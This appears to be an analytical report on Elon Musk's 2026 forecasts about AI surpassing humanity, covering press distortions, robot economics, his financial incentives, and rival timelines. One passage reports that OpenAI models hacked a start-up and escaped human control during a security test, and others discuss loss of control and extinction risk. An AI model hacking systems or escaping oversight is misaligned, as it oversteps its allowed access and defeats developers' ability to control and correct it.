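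At the same meeting Musk repeated that he expected useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. He gave no number, and *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) pointed out that Tesla's own report had a dash instead of a figure for Optimus capacity. To Musk's credit, this date has changed less than his earlier ones. Axios (2026) reported in January that he expected Tesla to sell humanoid robots by the end of 2027, and he still said much the same in December.

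Tesla may still make millions of humanoid robots in the 2030s, even though its robots did no useful work in January 2026, because new products often grow slowly at first and then very fast. But nobody has yet shown that a humanoid robot can do a builder's job for a full shift, let alone for six months. Musk also has a strong reason to talk up Optimus. He expects it to eventually make up about 80% of Tesla's value, according to Axios' *Musk* (2025).

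### Abundance and "universal high income"

Musk's reply to Holz makes more sense as a statement about economics than about Manhattan. Economic output depends on the number of workers and how much each produces. Robots could increase the number of workers almost without limit, and Musk expects this to create abundance. In November 2025 he told Tesla shareholders that humanoid robots would multiply the world economy by 10 or even 100, and that Optimus would "eliminate poverty", The Post Millennial reported.

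People who lose their jobs to robots also need a way to buy what the robots make. Musk proposes a "universal high income", a phrase he was already using in a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister (Gulf News, 2026). The better-known universal basic income is a regular payment that keeps everyone above some minimum. A universal high income would let anyone have "almost anything they want", Musk told Tesla shareholders in December 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg.

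In April 2026 Musk proposed paying it through federal government checks, according to *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026). He returned to the idea around the weekend of the Manhattan exchange, writing, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury." He expected no inflation, because AI and robots would increase output faster than the government increased the money supply. *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) noted that he offered no timetable or way of funding the payments.

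The argument about inflation is sound as far as it goes. Economists write it as

*M* × *V* = *P* × *Y*,

where *M* is the amount of money, *V* how often each dollar changes hands in a year, *P* the price level and *Y* output. If *V* stays the same, prices hold steady as long as output grows as fast as the money supply.

But it doesn't allow for a high income at the start. If robots made the American economy ten times larger (the lower of Musk's two multiples) in 20 years, it would grow 12% a year. The United States has about $23 trillion in circulation and in bank accounts, by the usual broad measure. Creating 12% more in the first year would yield $2.8 trillion, or about $8,000 for each American, which is roughly half the official poverty line for somebody who lives alone. After 20 years of such growth, the same rule would allow about $80,000 each at the same prices. People who lost their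 jobs early in the boom would need the money long before the government could safely print that much, so it would have to tax or borrow in the meantime.

The economist Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania agrees that work is heading toward full automation, but she thinks Musk expects it too soon. In *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (Rogelberg, 2025), she says that robots are still expensive and specialized, and that progress in a technology as old as machinery tends to get harder.

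The best reply to Marinescu is that humanoid robots could get cheap quickly once factories mass-produce them. A $20,000 robot that works 16 hours a day for three years costs $1.14 an hour, plus electricity and repairs, and few human workers could compete with that. The hourly cost depends almost entirely on how long the robot lasts. Musk told investors in October that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. A robot that ran nonstop and lasted a month would cost $27 an hour, which is close to what some human builders earn, and Holz's project would use up 30 million robots instead of 5 million. Marinescu's doubts about the date look reasonable until Tesla or a competitor shows that its robots last for years.

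Samuel Solomon, a labor economist at Temple University, told Rogelberg that even if the robots create enormous wealth, somebody has to find the political will to share it. A reporter raised a similar concern at the White House on 29 September 2026. When Musk said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself, the reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that jobs have always changed, and cited the buildings once full of people who calculated bank interest by hand (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). Those clerks could move to other jobs, but Musk expects robots to do those jobs too, so his example doesn't really answer the reporter.

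Musk could give a better answer, which is that governments can send money to everyone quickly when enough voters need it, as the United States did three times during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Inflation followed, and economists still argue about how much the payments contributed, but Musk expects output to boom, which it was not doing then. Falling prices would also help people with little money, whether or not they receive payments, if robot makers compete. If one or two companies own most of the robots, they can keep prices high and keep the gains.

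Some things would stay scarce regardless, such as land in Manhattan, which labor can't increase. Robots could put up the same buildings on cheap farmland, but people pay high rents in Manhattan largely to be near the people and places there. A universal high income might simply push those rents up.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that people would also have to find new ways to form meaningful relationships, since most now form through work. Musk raised a similar worry in 2024, when he asked whether life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better than people, and suggested that people's role might be to give AI meaning.

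## How news outlets reported the post

No large international news organization appears to have reported Musk's forecast in the month after he posted it. Coverage came mostly from small or regional outlets in India, Pakistan, Ukraine and the Middle East.

Three outlets had the story by 22 June. One was Inshorts, an Indian app that cuts each news story to about 60 words. Another was The CSR Journal, an Indian magazine named after corporate social responsibility, which published *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Four Years*. The third, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, is the regional edition of an American management magazine and listed its article on its *AI and Machine Learning* page that day. Two more outlets followed on 23 June. Dunya News, a Pakistani television channel, published *AI technology will soon surpass human intelligence, predicts Musk* (2026)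 on its website. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, published *Ілон Маск назвав терміни появи ШІ сильнішого за людство* (2026), with text taken from itechua.com.

Larger outlets were interested in Musk's predictions. On 12 June, the day SpaceX's shares began trading, Fortune published Rogelberg's *Despite his new trillionaire status* (2026), about another of his conversations with Diamandis and his belief that money will stop mattering. In January, Fortune had also included his forecast that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined in a list of his predictions. By June the forecast was no longer new, since Musk had given nearly the same date at Davos, and his one-sentence reply on X contained little else to report. After he repeated the forecast to The Economist, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti covered it in *Маск рассказал, когда ИИ станет умнее человечества*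 (2026), published on 23 July.

| Outlet | Headline | "Probably" | "Sum" | Years given | Diamandis's post | Earlier forecasts | Outside expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inshorts | "AI will probably surpass sum of human intelligence in 4-5 years" | Kept | Kept | 4 to 5 | Quoted | None | None |
| The CSR Journal | "Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Four Years" | Lost | Text only, as "collective" | 4 in headline, 4 to 5 in text | Quoted | Several, including Davos | None |
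| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | "Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years" | Only in Musk's quoted post | Text only | 5, or "4 or 5" in the quoted post | Quoted at length | None about AI passing humans | None, only X users |
| Dunya News | "AI technology will soon surpass human intelligence, predicts Musk" | Lost | Text only, as "combined" | "Soon" in headline, 4 to 5 in text | Summarized loosely | None | Unnamed "experts" |
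| InternetUA | "Elon Musk names the date for AI stronger than humanity" (translated) | Weakened to "may" | Text only, as "combined" | 4 to 5 in text | Not explained | AGI in 2026 | Unnamed heads of AI laboratories |

### "Probably" turned into "will" and "could"

Of the five outlets, only Inshorts put "probably" in its headline. Only MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East printed Musk's sentence word for word, but in its own summary it wrote that AI "could" surpass everyone combined. The CSR Journal wrote that AI was "on track" to do so, and Dunya News wrote that it "will".

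These words express very different levels of confidence. Somebody who gives an event a 5% chance can still write that it "could" happen, while "will" expresses certainty. Musk's "probably" is much stronger than "could" but weaker than "will". Dunya News' readers would have thought he was still as certain as he had been in December 2024.

RIA Novosti was also inconsistent in July about how certain Musk was. Its headline used a Russian verb meaning that he allowed for the possibility, but the article's summary described him as convinced that AI may pass humanity in about five years.

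Outlets that quoted Musk directly were not always more accurate. At Davos in January, he said AI would be smarter than any one human "no later than next year", and then that it would be smarter than all of humanity "probably by 2030 or 2031". Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively*, a report from the Indian news agency ANI, joined the two predictions with an ellipsis that removed "probably" and the years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* kept the words but attached "no later than next year" to the sentence about all of humanity, so the quotation seems to give two deadlines for the same event, 2027 and 2031.

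In June, The CSR Journal quoted the Davos forecast as "By 2030 or 2031, AI could be smarter than all of humanity combined." Musk had said "will" rather than "could" and "collectively" rather than "combined". The magazine got the years right, but it put a paraphrase in quotation marks and made him sound less confident than he was.

### "4 or 5 years" turned into "within four years"

The CSR Journal gave the forecast as "four to five years" in its first sentence but left out the later year in its headline. This moved the last possible date from June 2031 to June 2030. If AI passes the sum of human intelligence in early 2031, the headline will be wrong even though Musk's forecast was right.

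The shorter deadline can also lower the event's probability from above 50% to below it. A forecaster might see a 60% chance that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence by mid-2031, with 15 percentage points of that falling in the final year. That leaves a 45% chance by mid-2030, so he could agree with Musk's post but not with the magazine's headline.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East rounded the other way, to five years, which distorted Musk's forecast much less. Its wording in the text, "within the next five years", keeps his outer deadline of mid-2031 and omits only the suggestion that AI might get there in four.

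### "The sum of all human intelligence" turned into "human intelligence"

Three of the five headlines refer only to "human intelligence", without mentioning the sum. The shorter phrase could mean the intelligence of an ordinary person, the cleverest person or everyone together. Most readers would probably take it to mean one person's intelligence, because people more often compare AI with one human than with eight billion.

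Readers who took the June headlines to be about a single human would think Musk had made a weaker claim than he did. At Davos he had expected AI to pass any single human by the end of 2027 at the latest, so these readers would conclude that he had pushed that forecast back to 2030 or 2031.

In January, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote in a headline that Musk predicted AI would "Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026", and in June that it would "Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years". The January headline referred to AI surpassing any one human, and the June headline to AI surpassing all humans combined. Someone who saw only the headlines would think Musk had pushed his date back by about five years in five months.

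The shortening also left out the high threshold that made the post unusual. Headline writers had room for it, since Inshorts included the word "sum", and "all humans" is shorter than "human intelligence".

### How Holz's robots became Musk's

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East credited the claim about building Manhattan to David Holz's account and printed Musk's reply separately. It softened the claim by asking, "What if five million humanoid robots could build Manhattan in six months?", but readers could still tell that Holz had raised the idea and Musk had only supported it.

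The CSR Journal mentioned neither Holz nor Manhattan. It wrote that Musk imagines AI-powered robots transforming industries and leading to "amazing abundance for all". This is a fair account of his views, since the quote is accurate and he has often said similar things about robots. But the article didn't tell readers that the quoted words were his entire response to somebody else's idea.

Dunya News went further, writing that "in another post" Musk had predicted an extraordinary era in which output rises and costs fall sharply. The post was almost certainly the same four-word reply to Holz, which contains no forecast of output or costs. The channel also wrote that, in Musk's vision, Optimus could take over dangerous and repetitive jobs in factories, logistics and construction, but he didn't mention Optimus in either reply. The CSR Journal has a very similar passage about Optimus, so the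 two may have worked from the same earlier article, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the account is right.

The Indian news site NewsBytes made the clearest mistake. Its full story credited the original post with the estimate of how many robots it takes to build Manhattan, but its short summary attributed the estimate to Musk.

The mistake is easy to make because Musk's reply makes no sense unless the reader knows what he was replying to, and explaining that takes a sentence about Holz, who is much less famous. A writer short of space can save that sentence by attributing Holz's idea to Musk. The Diamandis exchange was safer to shorten because Musk's forecast makes sense without Diamandis's post.

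InternetUA made a similar mistake with the forecast itself. It reported Musk as saying that AI's progress increasingly depends on computing power and energy as well as on algorithms. He has said such things elsewhere, but not in this post. Diamandis brought up computing power and energy in his own post, to argue that they were not enough. Somebody seems to have attributed the subject to Musk and reversed the point. InternetUA also described the exchange as a discussion between the two men and never mentioned X, so it reads like a report of an interview.

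The outlets differed on whether Musk agreed with Diamandis, and the exchange gives some support to both readings. The CSR Journal wrote that Musk's comment "aligns with" Diamandis's views, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that Musk "contested" them.

### Experts and editors

None of the five articles quoted a named outside expert on whether the forecast was plausible. Dunya News wrote that "a large number of experts" did not fully agree with Musk because several scientific and technical barriers remain before AI reaches human level, but it didn't name the experts or the barriers. InternetUA cited unnamed heads of large AI laboratories as saying that AGI would probably come gradually. Gradual progress could still reach the sum of human intelligence by 2031 if it is fast enough, so this isn't really an objection to the forecast.

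InternetUA was the only one of the five to publish its own opinion. In a note below the article, the editors called the forecast more of a hypothesis than a precise prediction and complained that debates about AGI often mix technical achievements with marketing. Both complaints are reasonable, since Musk named no test and sells AI. The editors also objected that progress depends on energy, computing power and good data, not just on larger models, but their own article had wrongly attributed this view, except for the point about data, to Musk's post.

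*1 Billion AI-Powered Robots and a Doubling of the Global Economy*, which the Ukrainian business site Dengi.ua published no later than 8 July, reported an economist's blog post about a very similar forecast. The economist, Roman Komyza, chairs a Ukrainian center for economic integration and sustainable development. He discussed a prediction that within five years AI would surpass all human intelligence, and that 100 million to a billion humanoid robots would double the world economy. Musk's June post mentions neither robots nor the economy. The robot numbers match those Musk gave Forbes on 18 May, so Komyza was probably responding to that interview.

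### Reactions on X

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the forecast had "left the internet divided", but the three X users it quoted were all critical. Three people are also too few to show how opinion was split.

One of them wrote, "Intelligence without a soul is not true intelligence." If that is right, AI can never exceed the sum of human intelligence, whatever it can do. But the objection is about what to call intelligence, and it would make no practical difference to a scientist or an accountant whose work a soulless machine did better.

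The magazine wrote that TechySwift, who called the forecast "possibly true but meaningless", was echoing this view. In fact TechySwift's comparison of all mammals with all humans was about adding up minds, not about souls. Mammals win it by definition, since humans are mammals. Ants would have made a better example. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion of them. An ant has roughly 250,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion, so the totals are

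2 × 10¹⁶ × 2.5 × 10⁵ = 5 × 10²¹ for ants and

8.2 × 10⁹ × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ for people.

By this count ants passed the sum of human intelligence long ago, by a factor of seven, and nobody noticed.

The third user, Clay_phi, objected that people like Musk talk about the forecast "like it's a good thing", when AI companies copy the human mind "uncompensated" and then sell it to employers for less than workers cost. Clay_phi didn't dispute the forecast, and this complaint about who profits becomes more serious if Musk is right. None of the articles discussed it further.

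### What readers would have got right and wrong

All five articles give the main facts below their headlines. They explain that Musk was comparing AI with humanity as a whole, and they include his range of four to five years, though one does so only by quoting his post. The shortest article, from Inshorts, is the most accurate. Its 60 words cover only Musk's claim and the post he was answering, which left no room to add anything he hadn't written.

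Readers would have learned much less about his record. The CSR Journal repeated his Davos date, so a careful reader could have worked out that the forecast was almost the same as in January. But no article mentioned that he had given 2029 as the date in March 2024, or that he had wrongly expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Without those earlier forecasts, readers could not tell whether "4 or 5 years" was a new estimate or an old one that he had already pushed back.

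The five outlets left out most of Musk's financial interest. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and Dunya News called him the chief executive of xAI, and InternetUA linked the forecast to xAI's strategy of building large computing clusters. But none of the five mentioned SpaceX or its recent share sale. Inshorts called Musk the world's first trillionaire without adding that the sale had made him one.

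## What Musk and his critics said from July to December 2026

On 23 July 2026 The Economist published a 90-minute interview in which Musk repeated his forecast, this time to a journalist who asked follow-up questions. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, interviewed him at Tesla's factory in Texas. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* calls it his first extended interview since SpaceX's listing. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* notes that he had cancelled an interview with CNBC earlier that month.

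Musk told Beddoes that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in "around five years", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). When she repeated the number, he answered, "Roughly five years is my guess." He added that AI would be able to do essentially anything better than humans, "apart from being human perhaps".

### How the July forecast differs from the June one

Five years from the interview is 23 July 2031, a month after the end of the window Musk forecast in June and seven months after its middle. But "around five" could mean four and a half to five and a half years, which gives a range of January 2031 to January 2032. That range overlaps with the June window and just touches the date he gave at Davos. He also wrote "probably" in June but said "may" in July. The July version is slightly later and less confident, but the difference is too small to count as a revision.

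The repetition casts more doubt on the forecast than the change of wording does. Musk said five years in January and roughly five years in July, so his horizon did not clearly shorten in those six months. That is too short a period to show much when he rounds to whole years, but if he still says "five years" in mid-2027, the predicted date will have moved again.

Musk did make his forecast more specific. His June post named no test, but his remark about AI doing everything better suggests that he means ability and not just computing power. If people still do any task better than AI in mid-2031, apart from "being human", that will be evidence against his forecast. The trade publication Advanced Television missed this distinction when it reported that "AI compute" would exceed the sum of human intelligence, which is a much easier target to meet.

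Josh Bersin, a human-resources industry analyst, objected to Musk's exception for "being human", which he argued is what intelligence is all about. In *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, he draws on philosophers from Aristotle to Kant, divides intelligence into horsepower, information, judgement and wisdom, and thinks AI may lack quite a bit of it.

Bersin's four parts make "sum" even harder to define, because nobody knows how much judgement is worth a given amount of horsepower. His objection is weaker against the claim about ability, because one can test judgement by comparing how well people's decisions and AI's turn out. Wisdom might require having lived a human life, in which case AI will never have it, but Musk had already set that aside.

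Bersin also hopes his argument "calms your fears" about losing your job to AI. He has products to sell too. The same page promotes a book on how AI "superpowers" workers and an assistant called "The AI Superintelligence for HR".

### Control, chimpanzees and the 10 to 20% estimate

Beddoes asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He replied that human control was "unlikely" by then. His wording was tangled, but he evidently meant that AI will be further above people than people are above chimpanzees, and that nobody can imagine chimpanzees being in charge.

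Unlike chimpanzees, which did not design humans, people choose how to train AI and own the data centers it runs on. The analogy leaves out this advantage, which only helps if training reliably produces the behavior developers want. The Economist recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). One failed test is weak evidence about 2036, but those models were nowhere near as capable relative to their developers as Musk expects AI to be by then.

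A commentary about the interview, published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, added that chimpanzees survive because of human benevolence, not because they have anything to bargain with. They are also endangered, largely because people want the land they live on, which shows that a stronger species can harm a weaker one without hating it.

Beddoes reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and asked whether he had changed his mind. "It's not zero," he said, and added that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked whether it was still 10 to 20%, he answered that in the long run we are all dead and talked about the heat death of the universe. According to summaries on Huxiu and on the transcript's own page, he still holds the old estimate, but he neither confirmed nor withdrew it, and "not zero" could also mean a much lower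 figure.

She then asked if he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up. According to the transcript, he replied, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." For the capsule that SpaceX flies to the space station, NASA's limit was a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew, who are volunteers. A 10 to 20% chance is 27 to 54 times higher.

Musk's view of pausing AI has changed. In 2023 he told two members of Congress that he would pause advanced AI if he could. He has since said that he at times thinks people "probably shouldn't press" a stop button even if they had one, because abundance is the most likely outcome. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a gamble that will most likely turn out wonderfully can still be a bad one if the unlikely outcome is bad enough.

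Suppose, very generously, that abundance would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 62 million people die each year, so a year's delay would cost 62 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by

62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76%,

or about three quarters of a percentage point. If the risk is anywhere near 10%, a year of safety work could plausibly reduce it by that much. If it is one in a thousand, no delay could.

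His other argument, that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, is better. He gave his own history as evidence. He helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and he now considers Anthropic the leader. "All roads lead to acceleration", he said, so one can either be sad about it or "join the club". He is probably right that he can't stop AI, since several companies and at least two countries are competing. But he could also have learned from this history that founding another laboratory speeds up AI development, and he went on to found xAI.

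He gave a stranger version of this argument in August to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that it can't matter who builds something first if nobody will be able to control it. One possible answer is that whoever trains the first such system may choose its values before losing control of it. Musk came closer to saying this in December, when he suggested giving AI the goal of maximizing humanity's overall freedom of action, according to Huxiu's edited translation of a podcast. This answer still depends on developers being able to instil values reliably, and it gives no new reason to trust Musk's choice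 of values.

### Letting rival laboratories check each other's models

In the interview, Musk endorsed a recent proposal by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, that the American government set up a body through which the industry would test its own models for dangers. He also suggested that laboratories hold a call every week or two to discuss safety problems, and that each give its competitors a week or two to examine a new frontier model before releasing it. He wanted Chinese laboratories to take part, and reviewers to report any risks to both the American and Chinese governments.

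The plan is closer to a warning system for governments than to the alternative to government oversight described in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026), since officials would still decide what to do about a reported risk. "The competitors can keep each other honest," Musk said. He argued that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model is safe to release, while rivals have that knowledge and would be eager to find fault.

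There is a little evidence that this can work. According to Huxiu, the American government had halted the release of a frontier model only once, and it did so after Amazon, a competitor, went to the White House. The case also shows that much currently depends on whether a company decides to speak up.

席 (2026), in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, objected that companies reviewing each other have conflicts of interest and keep secrets from one another, and that governments, research institutes and the public also need to take part. A laboratory that is behind could gain by raising a false alarm that delays a rival, while laboratories that review each other repeatedly may learn to go easy on each other. Requiring reviewers to publish their evidence would help with false alarms. Leniency is harder to detect because outsiders would see only a clean report, so the plan probably needs some reviewers who don't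 sell AI.

Two weeks is also a short time for a review. If six laboratories each released a model every two months, each would have 30 rival models to review a year, which is 30 to 60 weeks of reviewing. A check before release also comes too late to prevent accidents like OpenAI's, which happened while the company was still testing.

Musk would also have to cooperate with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to whom he had lost in court. "If we have to talk, we'll talk," Musk told The Economist. The plan requires little sacrifice from him, but it is a sensible addition to government testing and would be useful even if his forecast is wrong by decades.

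### Newer dates, and Marcus's complaint

Musk made two more dated forecasts by the end of September. In one, a 31 August reply to Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, he said that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) softened this to say that AI would match or exceed people in nearly all digital work.

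In September Musk replied to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had predicted in 2021 that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, pointed out that "beat" could mean several things. Musk's prediction was also different from Chollet's and much bolder. Chollet was writing about scientists' methods, such as simulation and large-scale data analysis, and a science can come to depend on computers without AI outdoing the scientists.

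| Date in 2026 | Musk's prediction | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| January, Davos | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, 2027 at the latest |
| June, reported by NDTV | AI smarter than humans "in every way" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| 23 July, The Economist | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | Around July 2031 |
| 23 July, The Economist | Humans probably no longer in control | July 2036 |
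| 31 August, X | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 |
| September, X | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, 2028 at the latest |

If "beat all fields" roughly means being smarter than any human, both Davos dates moved back by a year in eight months. But the September phrase may be stricter, because AI would have to beat the best specialists in every field.

The September forecast is also hard to reconcile with the July one. In July, Musk linked AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence to AI doing everything better than people, which he expected around 2031, but in September he expected AI to outperform people in every field by 2028. He hasn't explained the difference. Perhaps the September forecast covers only intellectual fields, while the July one included physical work, which will take longer because it requires robots. Or perhaps the sum refers to the quantity of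 intelligence, and the extra three years are for building enough chips.

Marcus responded to the August post within days. He wrote that Musk had "quietly" pushed his April 2024 forecast back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus had again offered a million-dollar bet, and Musk again hadn't replied.

Marcus is largely right about the dates. The two forecasts aren't identical, since the new one leaves out physical work and the old one was about being smarter than any one person. But the target date slipped two years over a period of 2.4 years, or ten months for each year. Musk's defenders can point out that the time left until the target shrank from about 21 months to 16, though at that rate it would take several more years to reach zero.

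Marcus also wrote that AI had met approximately none of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024, which include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. That count was harsh, and it looks less accurate now. Another of the challenges is to turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and by the end of 2026 AI could do this for some very difficult proofs. Musk's forecast could still be too early despite this progress.

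Marcus also blamed journalists, complaining that they usually report Musk's predictions without looking up the earlier ones. He named Beddoes as an exception. None of the five outlets that reported the June post mentioned the missed date of 2025, which supports his complaint. Mehta did list Musk's forecasts from 2017, 2024 and January 2026, but concluded that his timeline "keeps shrinking", which is true only of the change from 2017 to 2024. The dates have moved later since 2024, but Mehta described the change from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 as moving the date forward.

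### Worship, and trillions of people

Musk gave no newer date for when AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. On 1 December he was the first guest on *God Coded*, a podcast from the Jewish magazine Tablet, and talked about what would happen after AI passed that point. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* (2026) reports that he expects digital intelligence to surpass humanity's by several orders of magnitude, so that even trillions of people could not compete.

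The growth of computing power gives a rough idea of when that might be. A trillion people is 122 times the present population, or about seven doublings. If AI has as much compute as all human brains by December 2031, the middle estimate at current growth, and keeps doubling every nine months, it would match a trillion brains in early 2037. In Huxiu's translation, Musk also suggests that machine intelligence could be millions of times greater than biological intelligence. A factor of one million takes 20 doublings, which AI would complete in late 2046 at the same rate. Both dates assume that companies can keep finding the money and electricity for such growth.

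Liel Leibovitz, the host, asked whether people would make an idol of AI. Musk thought some inevitably would, because "people worship just about anything." This is probably his safest prediction of the year, since the engineer Anthony Levandowski had already founded a church devoted to AI by 2017, when chatbots could barely hold a conversation. Because people have also worshipped rivers and cats, the prediction has very little bearing on how capable AI will become.

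On the same podcast Musk repeated that the chance of superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity is "not zero", according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. He wanted to keep humans as a safety net, because they have shown that they can survive on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. His chimpanzee analogy, which he used again, supports keeping humans as a backup in case AI breaks down, but not as protection if AI turns against people. Chimpanzees might well outlive us if something destroyed our power stations and farms, but they could not protect anyone from humans.

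### Whether Musk profits from his forecasts

The Economist wrote that Musk's optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". Marcus wrote that Musk's projections often miss in the direction that drives up his stock. SpaceX's value had risen to $2.6 trillion within days of its listing, then fallen to $1.6 trillion by the time of the interview. Musk had good reason to sound excited about AI in July, because a 1% rise in the share price would have added $16 billion to the company's value.

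Musk's warnings about AI are evidence that he isn't just selling it. A salesman doesn't usually tell customers that his product may escape control and kill them, especially when that invites regulation, and Musk's warnings began long before xAI. But warnings can also promote AI, because a technology that could end humanity must be extremely powerful, and investors may hear only that part. His warnings have also become milder as his stake in AI has grown. That fits the suspicion that he is selling, but it also fits his own explanation that he gave up on stopping AI because nobody could.

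Musk has been franker about robots, admitting in 2026 that Optimus production would start slowly and that the hands still needed work. These admissions are some evidence of candor, since they can lower Tesla's share price, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because investors can check next year's production and sue if an executive has misled them about it. Nobody can check in 2026 whether AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in 2031. Musk is most careful about claims that others can soon check, though his Optimus targets have still been far too high.

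None of this makes the forecast false. Somebody who sincerely expected AI to surpass humanity would also buy chips and found an AI company, so his investments could be a result of his beliefs as easily as a cause of them. What the financial interest does affect is how much anyone should learn from hearing him say it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a forecast is right should change by the factor

P(he makes the forecast if it is right) / P(he makes the forecast if it is wrong).

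Suppose Musk would make this forecast 95% of the time if it were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong, because making it benefits him either way. He would then be only about 1.2 times as likely to make it if it were right, so a listener who thought it 50% likely to be right should raise that estimate only to 54%. A forecaster who had nothing to gain and had correctly said "not yet" in the past could raise the same listener's estimate much more.

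## How the forecast compares with other forecasts and with AI progress

As of December 2026, published forecasts for very capable AI ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they are also predicting different events. Most of those events are closer to Musk's forecasts of AI surpassing a single human than to his June forecast of AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence.

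### Altman's date for passing the human total

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the forecast most similar to Musk's. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that if OpenAI was right about its current path, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them by the end of 2028. Almost all the intellectual capacity outside data centers belongs to people, so he was describing the same threshold as Musk. His date is about two years before the middle of Musk's four-to-five-year range.

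Altman made a weaker claim than Musk, saying only that the crossing could happen by the end of 2028 and that OpenAI might be wrong. Someone who gave it a 20% chance by then and a 55% chance by mid-2031 could have made both men's statements. Altman's word "capacity" also suggests a quantity such as compute. If AI compute keeps doubling every nine months, it will match all human brains by the end of 2028 only if one brain needs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s or less. That figure is within Carlsmith's range but well below his middle figure.

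Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares AI with a smaller group of people than Musk does. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and thought it could come as early as 2026. A few million such copies might well outdo all of humanity at research, but they could not do the work of eight billion people unless each worked very fast.

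### The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast

The most detailed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027. This means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

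Their biggest single reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which fits

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

They then extended several trends, such as how good AI is at choosing research directions and how much of Anthropic's research it has automated. The resulting dates for AI replacing human researchers range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Some of these methods don't account for AI speeding up its own development any further, so their dates could be too late.

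Nearly all of this depends on how accurate METR's estimate is. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The model may have been wrong, but the measurement may have been too. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times. AI's contribution would then be only about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

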